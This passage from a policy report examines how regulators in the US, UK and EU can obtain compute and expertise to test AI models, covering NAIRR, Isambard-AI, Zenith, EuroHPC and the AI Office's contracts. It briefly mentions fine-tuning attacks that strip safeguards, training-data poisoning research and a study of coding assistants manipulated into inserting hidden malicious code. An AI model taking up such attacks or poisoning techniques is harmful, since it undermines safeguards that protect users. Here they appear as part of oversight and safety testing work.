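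The pilot's website also lists each project's title, abstract and allocated resources, along with its lead and the lead's affiliation. A developer could learn from this list that a regulator was attacking its model. It might learn earlier, because every provider has a representative on the matching committee. Applicants who want only government-funded machines can ask to be hidden from the non-government partners at this stage, and a regulator should always do so. But this only delays disclosure, because the website lists the project once it has its allocation.

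Timing is also an obstacle, because an investigation with a legal deadline can't wait three months for a machine. An agency can't avoid the wait by holding hours in reserve. Dahan and colleagues tell teams to apply when they are ready to start immediately, and projects that are slow to use their hours may lose some of them, according to Granted AI, a commercial directory of funding opportunities that reproduces text from the call. According to the same directory, the pilot may share records of a project's usage with funding agencies and researchers, usually in aggregate but possibly unfiltered.

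None of this matters much for a study like the one of 20 models, which involves no accusations and is more useful if other people can check it. Such a study also fits the research themes, which include improving the interpretability, security and trustworthiness of AI. Dahan and colleagues give benchmarking existing models for "capabilities, security, and trust" as an example of a suitable project. The 2024 list of themes explicitly mentioned research on AI safety. Reviewers may also accept projects outside the themes, though with lower priority.

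The duty to publish could still be a problem for this kind of research, because the most effective hostile training examples would help anyone who wanted to remove a model's safeguards. It is unclear whether the pilot would let a team withhold those examples and publish everything else, so the team should settle this before it applies.

A regulator could still use the pilot indirectly in its enforcement work by developing a test on a public machine, publishing the method, and then repeating the test privately on rented or purchased hardware when a case required it. Developing the test is usually the expensive part. Once the team has a reliable attack, repeating it against one small model costs little, and the regulator can start as soon as its own purchasing and security rules permit.

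NAIRR Secure, the pilot's branch for sensitive research, changes this less than its name suggests. The Department of Energy, which leads it with the National Institutes of Health, said at the launch that it was for research that needs "privacy and security-preserving resources". The pilot's January 2026 list includes one such resource, a secure environment for statistical analysis of federal data. According to America's DataHub Consortium's *Secure Compute Environment Testbed for a National Secure Data Service*, approved researchers can link and analyse datasets there for approved projects. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, received about $9 million to build it.

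An arrangement like this protects the data that goes into a project. It might suit a health regulator that wants to check a diagnostic model against patient records. An enforcement team also needs to keep secret its conclusions and the fact that it is investigating. It is unclear whether NAIRR Secure allows that secrecy, how a project gets in, and whether enforcement would count as research. A regulator should get written answers to these questions before it sends in anything confidential.

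### Obstacles for beginners

The pilot's experience requirement is a serious problem, but only for new teams. Reviewers consider what the team knows and whether it has worked at a similar scale before. Dahan and colleagues list failure to show this as a common weakness of proposals. Officials who want an allocation because they have never fine-tuned a model are therefore at a disadvantage.

Regulators' staff may also face additional scientific review. According to Granted AI, the pilot accepts proposals without merit-reviewed funding, such as a research grant, but subjects them to this extra step. University researchers often have such a grant already, while regulators' staff often don't because they work from their agency's own budget.

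The start-up route is the best way to avoid both problems. It requires little writing, and three months of test runs would give the team a record to describe in its full proposal. If even that is too difficult, the agency can first rent a chip for a few afternoons for less than $100. The proposal should also be modest, since a team that has completed forty runs can make a believable case for several hundred more and apply again later for the full 8,000.

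The agency could instead invite an experienced university group to join the application. That would probably improve its chances, but the academics might then do all the work on the model while the officials only read the results, which is the situation hands-on practice is supposed to change. The proposal has to state each person's role, so the agency could use it to commit its own staff to particular experiments.

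The help available after an award varies by machine. In June 2025, the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center, which runs Bridges-2, announced that NSF had given it extra money to assign an AI specialist to each of the 30 NAIRR projects there. Those teams also get help with data transfer, security and managing their allocations. For a first project, this support may be worth more than faster chips elsewhere. The pilot as a whole holds monthly office hours, and SDSC's *Exploring the NAIRR Pilot Portal Sandboxes* describes ready-made practice environments, which are open only to researchers, educators and students in the United States.

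### Federal agencies' use of the pilot

Federal agencies play a large part in running NAIRR. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* credits 13 partner agencies besides NSF. OpenMined's list of all 14 includes the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices that use AI, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI. The list does not include the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. An agency can be a partner or fund research without doing experiments itself.

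Searches found no projects led by a federal agency, including regulators such as the FDA or FTC. But the searches did not cover the pilot's Previous Awards page, which names the lead of every project, so such projects may exist. Agency staff could also be working on teams led by a university.

The limited evidence suggests that academics do most of the work on the resource. According to OpenMined, graduate students were most of the active users in the first year. Of the five projects that NSF highlighted after two years, four are at universities and the fifth is at an agricultural research institute.

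Two of the five projects are close to what a regulator might want to do. Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette built MalInstructCoder to find out whether an attacker could manipulate an AI coding assistant into adding hidden malicious code to output that looked normal. They identified a new risk, attacks that target the AI systems themselves rather than the software they produce. At Northeastern University, the National Deep Inference Fabric will use DeltaAI to let researchers across the country study the internal computations of large language models. A regulator's team could cite the first project in its proposal as evidence that the pilot already supports security testing, or the second as evidence that it supports close study of a model's internals.

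## Access to the UK AI Research Resource

The UK AI Research Resource (AIRR) gives researchers and companies free computing time on two supercomputers, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol and Zenith at the University of Cambridge. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funding agency, handles most applications. A small project can start about a month after the team applies, compared with five months for the consumer regulator's study on the American pilot. Access is harder for public bodies, however. The UK's medicines regulator can lead a project, but Ofcom and the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, probably need a partner. The AI Security Institute has its own priority access.

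### The machines

Isambard-AI has 5,448 of NVIDIA's GH200 (Grace Hopper) chips, four in each of its 1,362 nodes (computers that work together as one). It has four times as many H100-generation GPUs as all the machines on the American pilot's January 2026 list combined. According to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*, it ranked 11th in November 2025 on the TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers. Slides from ExCALIBUR (2024), a British research programme on software for very large computers, imply 96 GB of memory per GPU. A 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits therefore needs two chips, and a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits needs eleven, spread over three nodes.

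Isambard-AI's advertised speed is about ten times what a training run would get. McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods (2024), in *Isambard-AI*, give the speed as over 21 exaflops, or 21 million trillion operations a second. That matches NVIDIA's maximum for calculations with 8-bit numbers when half of the numbers are zero. The maximum for 16-bit numbers, without assuming any zeros, is about 5.4 exaflops, and a training run that used every chip at 40% utilisation would get about 2.2 exaflops.

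Zenith is a newer machine at Cambridge. insideHPC's *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (2026) reports that the government spent £36 million to make the university's supercomputing centre six times as powerful. Zenith's first users got access in August 2026, and on 15 October UKRI replaced Dawn, Cambridge's earlier AI machine, with Zenith on the Gateway application page. The University of Cambridge's *Zenith Quick Start Guide* lists eight AMD MI355X chips per node, each with about 309 GB of memory. One chip can hold the 70-billion-parameter model with plenty of memory left over, and four can hold the trillion-parameter model.

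The guide does not give the number of nodes. Two parts of Zenith ranked 67th and 68th on the TOP500, according to the trade publication Capacity, so the machine is probably much smaller than Isambard-AI. The ranking is based on 64-bit arithmetic, so it only roughly indicates speed on AI work.

Beginners should probably still prefer NVIDIA chips and train on Isambard-AI, but the difference may be small for simple jobs. According to the Cambridge guide, code written for NVIDIA chips in PyTorch, the software library behind most AI research, generally runs unchanged on Zenith. Users first have to install AMD's version of the library, though, and PyTorch's standard command for starting a training job does not yet work across several nodes. A user's home directory also holds only 50 GB, less than half of what the 70-billion-parameter model takes up, so models have to go in separate project storage.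 For a team that wants to run a very large open model, Zenith's memory is worth these inconveniences.

Isambard-AI users may find it hard to get help from staff at the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing (BriCS), which runs the machine. The University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer* reports close to 4,000 users and about 35 BriCS staff. BriCS is preparing a service that will run models for users. This would suit officials who only want to send prompts to a model, because they would not have to set up the software themselves.

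### The public routes

BriCS's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists three routes to Isambard-AI. Two of them, Gateway and Rapid Access, also lead to Zenith.

| Route | GPU-hours | Period of use | Who it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Up to 10,000 | Up to three months | Researchers in universities, industry and other UK organisations, including first-time users |
| Rapid Access | Up to 20,000 | Up to three months | UK-registered micro, small and medium-sized businesses |
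| AI Open Access | 50,000 to 1.4 million | Six or 12 months | Projects in priority areas of science, such as medical research and nuclear fusion |

The Gateway route is the only realistic one for a regulator's first project. Rapid Access is for businesses. According to the *AI open access call*, the deadline for the largest awards was 17 July 2026, and UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* lists previous GPU use as one of its criteria. In that call, applicants also review up to five of each other's proposals, and UKRI rejects applicants who don't submit their reviews on time. Companies can apply too, so a regulator's proposal could go to a firm it supervises for review.

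BriCS's *Applying for Access* rules out general access for development and testing because of conditions set by the machine's funders, so a team can't get a small trial first. The team has to use the Gateway award as its trial, and the award is large for that purpose.

UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* describes the application. The team fills in an online form and attaches two documents, and one member of the delivery team gives them a light review. The reviewer considers:

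- whether the project fits AIRR's scope and explains what is new in its use of AI
- what the project will produce, and how this will help the team and other researchers
- how it supports the government's industrial strategy, its missions (such as "safer streets") or another policy priority

The reviewer then places the application in one of three tiers. Every two weeks UKRI gives out the available computing time, starting with the top tier, where people who have never used AIRR come first. When there isn't enough time for everyone, UKRI chooses partly at random. Some middle-tier applications may also get time. UKRI does not reconsider rejected applications, but researchers can submit as many new ones as they like.

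Priority for newcomers is an advantage for regulators. In the UK, an inexperienced team would get priority if its proposal reached the top tier, whereas its inexperience would count against it on the American pilot. The team could still lose the draw, and the University of Bristol says every call for time on Isambard-AI has attracted more demand than the machine could meet.

Novelty is the harder condition to meet for staff who mainly want to learn. UKRI intends the route to support "upskilling" and welcomes AI training for staff as a project cost, but training earns no credit under any of the criteria. Repeating a published attack on a well-studied model would teach officials a lot but would probably score badly. In November 2025 UKRI asked only whether a project was in scope, whether AIRR would add value to it and whether anyone had raised concerns about compliance. Under the current criteria,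 the team needs a research question that nobody has answered, and the training has to be a by-product.

The consumer regulator's study of attacks on 20 small open models would qualify more easily. UKRI's examples of suitable topics include algorithms that resist adversarial attacks, and comparing the 20 models would be new if nobody had tested them in the same way. One Gateway award would cover the 8,000 H100-hours the study needs.

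The timetable could cause trouble after that, because the team has to use its hours within three months. It can't postpone the start after the award, and it can get an extension only in exceptional circumstances. Using 10,000 GPU-hours in three months means running an average of 4.6 GPUs day and night. Officials who ran jobs only during a 40-hour week would need 19 at once. Before applying, they should therefore learn to queue jobs to run overnight, perhaps on a rented GPU. A team that uses over 90% of its award before the three months are up can ask once for another 50%.

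### Which regulators can lead a project

UKRI's November 2025 guidance opened the Gateway route to registered businesses, charities, not-for-profit organisations and research organisations eligible for UKRI funding. The guidance does not list regulators as a separate category, so each regulator has to qualify under one of the existing ones.

UKRI lists the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) among the public sector research establishments, which can apply for any UKRI opportunity whose criteria they meet. The Environment Agency and the research establishment of the Health and Safety Executive are on the same list, so a body's enforcement powers don't disqualify it. The MHRA could also easily show a link to policy, because the government's missions include "an NHS fit for the future" and its industrial strategy covers life sciences.

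Neither Ofcom nor the Information Commissioner is on the list. UKRI usually gives government departments, agencies and non-departmental public bodies "non-standard" eligibility, which lets them apply only for specific opportunities, and the Gateway guidance does not mention them. Both regulators could still claim to be not-for-profit organisations, a term the guidance does not define. The University of Bristol's *How we built the UK's sovereign AI supercomputing stack* also invites public sector organisations to apply through AIRR's online portal and includes government among the machine's users. But UKRI decides eligibility, so either regulator should ask it for a written answer before drafting a proposal.

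Regulators could also ask UKRI to add them to its list of eligible organisations. UKRI's *Organisation eligibility* records that it added the College of Policing in October 2026. A public sector research establishment must have a clear research remit, get significant funding from a government department or UKRI, and mainly provide services for the government. Ofcom and the Information Commissioner would struggle to meet these criteria because their main job is enforcement, and fees fund most of that work.

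For now, the safer plan is for a regulator to join a project led by an eligible organisation. The application has to name the regulator too, because the University of Bristol's *Access Terms* allow accounts only for employees of organisations on the award. A university is the obvious partner, but its academics might do all the hands-on work. The MHRA might be a better partner, because it could lead a joint study with Ofcom and the Information Commissioner in which officials from all three run the experiments.

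UKRI also requires non-academic organisations to show that they are paying for part of the project, unless their work is fundamental research. For an organisation with 250 or more staff, the computer time can make up at most half of the total cost of a feasibility study, or a quarter of the total cost of experimental development. The amount the organisation must spend therefore depends on how UKRI values a GPU-hour. At Lambda's current price, 10,000 hours are worth about $40,000, so the organisation would need to spend another $40,000 on a feasibility study or $120,000 on experimental development. At the cloud price in ExCALIBUR's 2024 slides, about $12.50 per chip per hour, the hours would be worth $125,000 and the organisation would need to spend about three times as much.

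Staff time should cover most of this if UKRI accepts it as a cost. Three people working full time for three months at $100 an hour would cost about $156,000. That would be enough in every case except experimental development at the 2024 price.

### Conditions of use

Each user has to accept Bristol's terms on their employer's behalf and confirm that they have the authority to do so, so the first official to log in commits the whole organisation. Under the terms, the organisation must cover the university's costs if someone else makes a claim over the organisation's use of the machine. The university limits most of its own liability to £1,000. A regulator's lawyers should read the terms before anyone applies.

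Users must also share useful results with the public, so investigators would have to run confidential tests elsewhere, as they would with the American pilot.

Some safety tests could conflict with the rules on content. The terms forbid using the machine for purposes such as fraud, terrorism and pornography, and for "offensive, obscene, abusive" behaviour. A study of whether a model will write terrorist propaganda has a lawful purpose, but the team would fill its project folder with text that looks like a breach. Ofcom would often face this problem in its online safety work. The team should describe such tests in its proposal and get the university's agreement in writing, especially since the university can suspend a project it thinks is breaking the terms.

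The operators do not back up users' files. A regulator may have to show years later how it reached a finding, so the team should copy its results, settings and logs to its own storage every day.

### What the awards buy

Pre-training a new model is the most demanding use of an award, so it is a convenient measure of the award's size. The table applies the earlier formula to Isambard-AI, again assuming 400 trillion operations a second per chip. The size of the largest model follows from a common rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter. Training then takes 6 × parameters × 20 × parameters operations, so the number of parameters is the square root of (operations ÷ 120).

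| Award | Chips in constant use | Operations | Largest model | Value at Lambda's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway, three months | 4.6 | 1.4 × 10²² | 11 billion parameters | $40,000 |
| Gateway with the extra 50% | 6.8 | 2.2 × 10²² | 13 billion | $60,000 |
| Smallest Open Access award, 12 months | 5.7 | 7.2 × 10²² | 24 billion | $200,000 |
| Largest Open Access award, 12 months | 160 | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 130 billion | $5.6 million |

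With the Gateway award, a beginner would be limited to a model much smaller than 11 billion parameters. At the 23% utilisation of the smaller *LinMix* model, the limit falls to about 8 billion. If failed attempts also use up two-thirds of the hours, it falls to about 5 billion.

Even a perfect run would produce a weak model by current standards. The 11-billion-parameter model would learn from about 220 billion tokens, while the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 learned from 5.5 trillion. Developers train on far more text than the rule of thumb suggests because more text makes a model of a given size more capable. With the same 10,000 hours, a team could train a 1-billion-parameter model on 2.4 trillion tokens, which would probably be more useful for studying how training data affects behaviour.

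The largest award provides almost exactly as much computing as Olmo 3's main training run used, so a British team with the right expertise could in principle use it to train a similar model. Doing so would take about 3% of Isambard-AI's annual capacity.

The leading closed models took much more computing to train. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing used in AI, estimates that training OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or ten times the largest award. Isambard-AI would need about 107 days to do the same work if nobody else used it. Epoch estimates that xAI's 2025 model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which would take the whole machine seven years.

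The Gateway award is large for anything short of training a model from scratch, which a regulator rarely has a reason to do. It would cover 30,000 of the 20-minute fine-tuning runs described earlier, or keep a trillion-parameter model running on three Isambard-AI nodes for almost five weeks. On Zenith, the model would need only four chips, so it could run for the full three months with more than 1,000 GPU-hours left. The award may also allow more training on Zenith, because UKRI grants the same number of hours on either machine and AMD advertises about 2.5 times the H100's speed at 16 bits. It is unclear how much of that speed a beginner would get.

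### The AI Security Institute's priority access

The AI Security Institute has resources for AI work that few regulators could match. In June 2026 it reported funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion of computing. It also gets access to leading models before release.

The £1.5 billion is for machines that the institute shares with other users, and it includes the UK's exascale programme for even larger supercomputers. UKRI expects the government's investment in Isambard-AI and Zenith to pass £350 million by 2030, so most of the £1.5 billion seems to be for other machines.

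Neither the institute nor Bristol has published the number of GPU-hours the institute receives. The Science and Technology Facilities Council (STFC, 2024) hosts a design slide from a cybersecurity workshop that shows the institute with its own allocation of time on Isambard-AI, alongside the public schemes and the university's share. UKRI and the government can pause an Open Access project to make room for high-priority work or an urgent national need. The rule does not mention the institute, but the government could use it to free thousands of chips at short notice. A regulator has no such right, and its own project could be among those paused.

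Bristol's account of the machine's first year describes two of the institute's projects. In one, the institute worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute to test how easily someone could corrupt a model by planting documents in its training data. The other examined how descriptions of AI in the training data affect a model's later behaviour. Both were about training, which outsiders can't study properly through a closed model's API. The projects are good evidence that a government body can use a public machine for original research on AI safety, but weaker evidence that regulators could do the same, since the institute recruits specialists from leading laboratories and had experienced partners on the first project.

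There is no similar record of the institute using Isambard-AI to test closed models before their release. These tests may need little time on a public machine, because the model usually runs on its developer's computers. The institute's priority access probably matters more for research with open models and for training new ones.

Under UKRI's public rules, the institute might not qualify to lead a Gateway project either, because it is part of a government department. It got access through a separate government decision, and ministers could make a similar one for Ofcom or the Information Commissioner. Until they do, a joint project with the institute would let a regulator's staff work with experienced colleagues and perhaps use some of the institute's computer time.

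### Security on a shared machine

Isambard-AI has to serve thousands of academics and companies while keeping the institute's work separate from theirs. *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* (2024) describes how the system's designers tried to do this by dividing it into zones and adopting a "zero trust" approach, in which the system checks each request for access, even from someone who has already logged in. This is meant to stop an intruder who steals one password from reaching everything else.

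Academics can log in with their university accounts through a service called MyAccessID, while government users have a separate login. The designers followed a framework from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and arranged for outside monitoring. They also added kill switches that let operators cut off access quickly during an attack. Some protections, including encryption and the separation of users' work on shared hardware, were still unfinished in 2024.

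These defences are only for the lowest of the government's three classification levels, OFFICIAL, which covers most routine public business. Bristol's terms forbid anything above that level. The institute must do any SECRET or TOP SECRET work, such as tests that draw on intelligence about weapons, on other computers.

The terms do allow material marked OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, a label for information in the lowest security classification that needs extra care. A regulator might give that label to a developer's confidential safety report. But users, not the university, have to apply the extra controls. In practice, the team would need to encrypt the files, restrict access within its project and record who opened them. It would also have to accept that the university may share details of the project or its data with UKRI, or with other authorities if the law requires it.

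Other users already handle sensitive data on the machine. The company Prima Mente uses data from NHS blood tests there to study the early stages of Alzheimer's disease. This is an encouraging precedent for the MHRA. Bristol expects AIRR's portal to offer trusted research environments (locked-down workspaces for confidential data) but has not announced a date.

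## The European AI Office and public computers in the EU

The European AI Office can require developers to give it access to closed models, including their weights, for testing, but there is little sign that it has its own computers to do this. The EU's public supercomputers seem to be open to national authorities for research, but they are poorly suited to enforcement work. The office's safety unit has about 40 people, and the office pays outside organisations to build many of its tests, so its staff may learn less than their legal powers would allow.

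### What the Commission can demand from a developer

*Article 92* of the AI Act (European Commission) allows the office to test a general-purpose model to check compliance when the developer's documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale danger such as help with biological weapons. A warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts can prompt the second kind of evaluation. The office must consult the member states' representatives on the AI Board before evaluating a model, and it can begin by talking to the developer about its internal tests. A request for access must give reasons, a deadline and the possible fines, which go up to 3% of global turnover, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

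Article 92 mentions access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) fills in the details, and they are generous to the Commission. Access may include:

- the weights
- the computers that host the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs
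- everything the developer's own employees can reach

The developer must remove technical limits that would seriously hinder the evaluation, and the Commission can set a minimum speed for the service. An official who doubts that a closed model's safeguards would survive fine-tuning could therefore ask for the weights and fine-tune the model to find out. The regulation does not mention fine-tuning, so the official should specify it in the request.

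The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would record the tests, as far as confidentiality requires. This solves a problem that Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) describe in *Position* for outside auditors. A developer can watch what auditors do through an API and can withdraw their access. Auditors also often can't tell whether they are testing the version that customers use. The Commission could check this by comparing the weights under test with those on the machines that serve customers, but only if someone working for it knows how.

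The Commission can appoint independent experts to run an evaluation. It can pick members of the scientific panel directly, choose from a standing list or hold a tender. It must consider the experts' security arrangements and any contracts they have had with AI developers in at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, which is probably unavoidable because many of the best testers work for developers. The developer whose model is being evaluated can object to the choice.

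Whoever runs the test should keep careful records. If the Commission moves towards a fine, the developer gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually read the case documents without redactions, and they will look for a wrong setting or an unrepresentative set of questions. In an emergency, the Commission can act sooner and keep a model off the market on the basis of an apparent breach.

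So far, the office seems to have started by requesting information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set covered safety, security and independent evaluations, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. Unsatisfactory answers could lead to an evaluation under Article 92, but neither account describes one.

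### The office's staff and computers

Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports the best available figures, from a reply to the European Parliament by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge. The office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. That could mean as few as about 20 technical people in the unit. Stan counts 36 people in the safety unit. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* cites an estimate by the AI researcher Théophile Touzet that about 35 people supervise the most powerful models. The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff.

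The AI Office was adding 38 people as enforcement began, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), though it is unclear how many of them can test a model. Touzet thinks the job will probably take more than 150 people. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommends at least 160 by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Dagens PS blames the slow hiring largely on EU pay, which competes badly with salaries at AI companies. The safety unit had no head until December 2025, and Bertuzzi's *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (2025) noted that the office still lacked a lead scientific adviser.

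Some of the staff almost certainly know how to work with models. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the Commission recruited 27 technology specialists in two early rounds, and that the safety unit's first hires included people from Oxford, Google and the UK institute. It is unclear whether they work with models in their present jobs. The reply to Parliament and the press reports cover the staff's numbers, backgrounds and powers, but don't describe any experiments the staff ran.

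The office's computing is just as obscure. The clearest sign that it has any is a technical assistance contract, described below, that includes support for cloud infrastructure. EU Reporter lists the winners of a separate Commission contract for cloud services, including Scaleway and StackIT, but does not connect it with the AI Office. Such suppliers would suit the office because a regulator should not have to rent computers from Google to test Google's model. The other large American cloud companies also develop leading models or invest in the firms that do.

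A lack of hardware need not prevent a formal evaluation, since the Commission can demand access to the developer's machines. It would matter more for preparation, because staff who have never run a fine-tuning attack should rehearse it on an open model before trying it on a company's system. Renting a chip for this costs very little, so the obstacle is more likely to be staff time or permission to rent than money.

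### The contracts for outside help

In 2025 the European Commission invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety. Its notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, divides the work into six lots, five for particular risks and one for software.

| Lot | Subject | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Consortium led by FAR.AI |
| 2 | Cyberattacks | Unclear |
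| 3 | Loss of control over AI | Unclear |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | Lead unclear; FAR.AI is a subcontractor |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks | Technopolis Group and partners |
| 6 | Software and cloud support for testing agents | Unclear |

MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) puts the total at €9 million. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, gives €1.8 million for lot 1 and €2 million for lot 2. Six organisations share lot 1, which runs for three years and is worth about €600,000 a year. At the $100 an hour assumed earlier for an engineer, and treating a euro as a dollar, that pays for about three full-time engineers across all six.

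For each of the five risks, the contractor works out in workshops with the office how a model could cause harm and which test results should cause alarm. The contractor then adapts public tests, builds new ones that only the Commission can use, and writes a standard procedure for applying them. Keeping tests private is sensible because developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident. The office can also order harder work, such as red-teaming or an uplift study, which measures whether people do a dangerous task better with a model's help.

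The winners will do most of the building, according to their announcements. In *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, FAR.AI (2026) promises risk models, adversarial tests and regular briefings. Its partner SecureBio (2026) will supply existing biology tests, including its Virology Capabilities Test, develop others and build the infrastructure for running them. It will also compare models' scores with those of human experts. For the sociotechnical lot, Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026) lists a technical toolkit for checking compliance among the project's tasks. The project is due to finish at the end of 2028.

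The office's staff take part in the workshops and receive the briefings, so they should learn a good deal about risks and thresholds. They would have to run the tests themselves to learn how the tests work in practice. The standard procedures should let them do this, but it is unclear whether the contracts require the suppliers to train staff or hand over the records of failed runs.

### Research time on EuroHPC machines

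EuroHPC, a joint body of the EU, participating countries and industry members, funds supercomputers such as LUMI in Finland and Leonardo in Italy. Tan and colleagues list CroissantLLM, Minerva and Poro among the European language models that teams trained mainly with computing time granted by EuroHPC and national centres. They add that so many projects shared this time that none had enough to build a frontier model.

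EuroHPC's 2021 founding regulation opens its computers to public and private users, mainly for research and innovation, but also allows public-sector applications. Past EuroHPC calls for AI projects have listed public-sector bodies among the eligible applicants. A national market surveillance authority with a publishable research question therefore has a reasonable case for access, and a better one than Ofcom has under the UK's rules. It would still need to check the current call, because some routes to EuroHPC's AI factories, which combine computers with support services, are only for companies.

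It is less clear whether Commission staff can get access, because the ordinary calls are for organisations in participating countries and do not obviously cover a department of the Commission. The AI Office might do better through EuroHPC's governing board, which can set aside part of the EU's share of computing time for strategic initiatives. Destination Earth, the Commission's programme to simulate the planet's climate, got its time this way. The Commission holds half the votes on the board, so the office could plausibly get an allocation if its superiors asked for one.

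None of this creates a right to use the machines for enforcement. EuroHPC publishes the names of the projects it supports and expects reports on their results, which would expose an investigation. The operators and other users are outsiders to the case, and a developer could reasonably object if the Commission copied the developer's weights to a shared research computer. The power to demand a model under the AI Act is separate from EuroHPC's power to grant computer time, and the office would need its own secure machine, or the developer's, to examine a model it demanded. The office could still use the public machines to develop its tests, as with the American pilot.

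### PEReN, France's shared technical team

France set up the Pôle d'expertise de la régulation numérique (PEReN) by decree in August 2020. It is a small central government team of data scientists and engineers, attached administratively to the economy ministry's enterprise directorate. It works for ministries and independent regulators, including the data protection authority (CNIL), the media regulator (Arcom) and the competition authority. Regulators bring it technical questions, such as how a platform's recommendation system works, but make the legal decisions themselves. PEReN cannot impose fines.

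PANAME, a project that CNIL announced in June 2025, most closely matches these experiments. Its partners are building software to test whether a model reveals personal data from its training text. CNIL needs to know this because data protection law may apply to the model itself if someone can extract such data from it. CNIL leads the project and sets the legal framework, PEReN does most of the programming, the national cybersecurity agency contributes expertise in attacks, and academic researchers provide scientific guidance.

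Under this division of labour, lawyers and engineers work on the same problem before a case depends on it. CNIL's staff have to decide which results would count as a leak of personal data, and PEReN's have to turn that into a test. It is unclear how often CNIL's case officers run the software themselves. If they don't, most of the first-hand learning stays with PEReN.

### MÖVE, Germany's benchmark for public administration

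MÖVE (*Modelle für die öffentliche Verwaltung evaluieren*) comes from Bundesdruckerei, the state-owned company that prints Germany's passports. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) built it to help public bodies choose language models. In their experience, officials are often swayed by press coverage of a new release or assume that a German model must be better at German.

The team tested 39 models on ten German-language datasets, some of which it built and keeps private. The models had to summarise documents, answer questions and pick out the main topics of a text. The team also measured invented facts, energy use, how much the developer discloses, agreement with German constitutional values and knowledge of the political parties' positions. The best model varied by task. Size was a poor predictor of quality, which helps authorities that can only afford to run a small open model.

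The checks on the benchmark itself may be the most useful part for a regulator, because anyone who has done them will read a developer's table of scores more sceptically. A model's score depends on how its answers are marked. Counting the words a summary shares with a reference text takes little computing, but the results often differ from human judgement. Using another language model as the judge is more flexible, but it can give higher scores to long answers or to answers in its own style. Dalerci and colleagues therefore combined several methods and measured how far the judges agreed, how precise the scores were and how much the wording of a prompt changed them.

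MÖVE is still a tool for buyers. Its tasks involve only prompting, and it does not measure whether safeguards withstand attacks or how a model behaves as an agent. Company employees built it, so a regulator reading the published results gets a ranking but little of the experience gained in producing it.

### In-house staff, a shared team or contractors

An in-house team learns the most because its members choose the settings and see the failed runs, and they can explain in a hearing why they stopped where they did. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that developers' safety claims rest on the same kind of choices, including what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and that the rules do not require developers to disclose them as decisions. Staff who have made such choices themselves know to ask developers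 about them.

This would be expensive to copy across the EU, where national authorities enforce the rules for most AI systems that are not the AI Office's responsibility. If one authority in each of the 27 member states employed three full-time engineers at $100 an hour, they would cost about $17 million a year in total. Each team would also lose a third of its expertise whenever an engineer left.

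A shared team of 20 would cost about $4.2 million at the same rate and see enough cases to stay in practice. The regulators sharing it would have to wait their turn, and some could not legally show the team all their evidence. Case officers would learn mostly by explaining a problem to an engineer and reading the answer. An officer could learn more by sitting with the team for one full test, which takes days or weeks and needs no extra computers.

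Buying evaluations is the quickest way for a regulator to get expertise it can't hire on its pay scales. For subjects like virology it is the only realistic way, because no regulator will employ its own laboratory of virologists. Staff learn to write a specification and judge a report, but they don't see the attempts the contractor discarded unless the contract includes them, and they may not know which ones to ask for.

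The AI Office combines the first and third designs, which suits its size. It would get more from the contracts if suppliers had to deliver their code and complete logs, and if staff reran a sample of each test on an open model before accepting the test. Hungary has gone further by proposing to place EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies, as Martino Lena notes. Staff there could watch developers make the choices she describes. They would need practice of their own to notice a bad choice, and regular rotation so they didn't start thinking like the company.

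## Procurement, security approval and restrictions on models

For a US regulator, getting permission to run a downloaded model on rented chips can take longer than the experiment and cost more than the computing. Suppose the consumer regulator's three-person team asks to rent the 8,000 H100-hours for its study of 20 small open models instead of waiting for the NAIRR pilot. It needs a contract, a cloud company that meets federal security rules, a senior official's signature accepting the risk of the team's own set-up, and clearance for every model it wants to load, and different people usually make these decisions.

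### Buying the cloud time in the US

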